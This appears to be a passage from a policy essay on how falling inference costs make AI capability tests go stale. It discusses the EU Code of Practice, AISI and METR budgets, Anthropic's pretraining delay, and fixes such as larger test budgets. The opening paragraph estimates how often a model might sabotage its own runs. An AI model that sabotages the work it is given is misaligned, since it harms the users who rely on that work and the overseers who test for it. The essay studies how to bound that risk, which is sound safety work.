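Misbehaviour by the model itself raises a different problem, because the risk depends on how many times people run it. If a company watches 10,000 representative test runs and sees no sabotage, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which still allows up to 300 incidents in a million runs. If the cost of inference halves and people run the model twice as often, the same rate allows 600. But the company can also afford 20,000 test runs for the same money, and if those are clean too, the limit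 on the rate halves and the total returns to 300. A company can therefore offset the added risk from heavier use if it puts the savings into more testing.

### What the EU code and outside evaluators do

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further than the company policies. Developers who sign the July 2025 version agree to run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points they may define by time, training compute, inference compute or other measures. They must send the EU's AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and sooner if a model's capabilities change materially. The Code's examples of such a change include further training, new tools and more inference compute.

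A lower price isn't among the examples. A developer would probably have to update its report if it used cheaper inference to let its model reason for longer. If it only cut its price, so that customers could afford more attempts, it could argue that the model hasn't changed.

The Code also requires signatories to elicit a model's capabilities at least as well as realistic misusers could, including by adjusting the compute the model uses when it runs. This rightly ties the test budget to the attacker's resources, but signatories must estimate those resources themselves. They must also allow a safety margin for improvements after the test and for weak elicitation. The Code gives no figure for the margin, so two companies could comply with very different ones.

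AISI tests models with large budgets, up to 50 million tokens per attempt in its hacking exercises, and reports how the results change as the budget grows. The models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even these results are lower limits on what they can do.

In its late-2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR considered whether that model was dangerous and whether models developed over the following six months would be. It projected the abilities of those later models by extending the trend in time horizons. That trend reflects both better training and larger budgets, so the projection partly accounts for cheaper inference without measuring it.

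### Anthropic's delay of pretraining

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, which offers a practical test of how the company classifies efficiency work. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that Anthropic wanted to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment. Amodei added that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

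The delay applies to the start of one training run and doesn't restrict efficiency research. Lifland notes that Anthropic's research and development continues, and calculates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would use the time and compute for post-training instead. Nothing public rules that out, and if it's true, cheaper inference would let the company do more reinforcement learning during the pause.

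It's harder to say whether efficiency research falls under the 14-day wait discussed earlier, because neither the restriction nor the exemption mentions it. The promise, as Häggström quotes it, covers only research "aimed at" improving future models. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) says that safety and security work may use the new model during the wait.

The words "aimed at" make the classification depend on the researcher's purpose. Shrinking the KV cache of a released model to serve customers more cheaply isn't aimed at future models, but doing it to speed up reinforcement learning on the next model arguably is, even if the code is identical. A company can't enforce this distinction for long, because the training team can use the code written for customers the next day.

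Anthropic's staffing suggests a broader view of capabilities. Parekh lists reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference as the "key capability teams" from which Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, with more than 100 others now moving. If these are the company's own labels, it still counts inference work as capabilities work, as it did in 2023. This is better evidence than Amodei's description of AI-assisted chip optimisation as mundane, because he was discussing how dangerous it is to let AI do the work. A task can be harmless to automate and still be capabilities research. However, a team's label doesn't determine how Anthropic will treat each of the team's projects during the 14 days.

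The exact boundary matters little while the wait is so short. Using the AI Futures Project's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days if the company applied it throughout. The effect is small because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. An exemption for efficiency research would let engineers use a slightly better model two weeks sooner, so it would make little difference. It would matter more under the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants in law.

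Amodei's proposed law has a larger gap. According to the wording Lifland quotes, the wait applies to a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities". A company that made its existing model five times cheaper to run could therefore have five times as many agents working on the next model without triggering a wait. The proposal's risk assessments would not apply either, because they are due when a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally.

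### Possible repairs

Companies could keep their test results valid for longer without settling whether efficiency research is capabilities research. The easiest change is to test at the budget an attacker will have by the time of the next test. For a model due for another test in six months, that means multiplying the attacker's current budget by at least 1.6, or by 3.2 to be more cautious. At 3.2 times the budget, the earlier example of 200 tasks, with ten attempts at $10 each, would cost $64,000 instead of $20,000. A company that spends billions on compute can easily afford this, but the extra time is more of a nuisance. A model that writes 100 tokens a second needs 28 hours to write 10 million tokens, and almost four days to write 3.2 times as many.

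Developers of open-weight models should plan further ahead. Testing with fifteen times the current budget would cover three years of cheaper inference at the rate in the table, and would cost about $300,000 with the same suite. However, no budget covers future elicitation methods, and the trend may not hold for three years.

Evaluators could also publish a curve of results against cost instead of a single score. Suppose a model solves 20% of tasks at $1 each, 38% at $10 and 56% at $100. If the price of running it halves, its new score at $10 is its old score at $20, about 43%. The curve also shows whether results have levelled off. Gundlach and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish what their tests cost. Caparelli Piochi calls the problem an "evaluation staleness gap" and proposes capability tests that take account of the inference budget.

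A public curve for help with biological weapons would also show criminals how much to spend. A company could keep that curve private and show it to outside reviewers. But Anthropic must obtain an external review only if a report covers a model above the company's threshold for automated AI research and leaves out important information, or if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, asks for one. Anthropic could voluntarily show reviewers the curves for other models.

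The remaining option is to retest a model once the price of using it has fallen by a stated amount, such as threefold. At 2.5-fold a year, the price of an unchanged model would take about 15 months to fall that far, so Anthropic's regular reports would nearly always come first. The rule would be more useful for open-weight models and for sudden savings like the one OpenAI reportedly found in June. The cost of completing a fixed set of tasks would be a better measure than list prices, because a company can change its profit margin and doesn't pay list price for internal use.

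The same set of tasks could reveal improvements in elicitation. If a tenfold larger budget adds 18 points, a threefold fall in price adds about 9. A company could run some harmless tasks every month at a fixed cost, using the best current methods, and repeat its expensive tests for dangerous abilities whenever the score rose by 9 points. It wouldn't need to know whether cheaper tokens or better prompting caused the rise.
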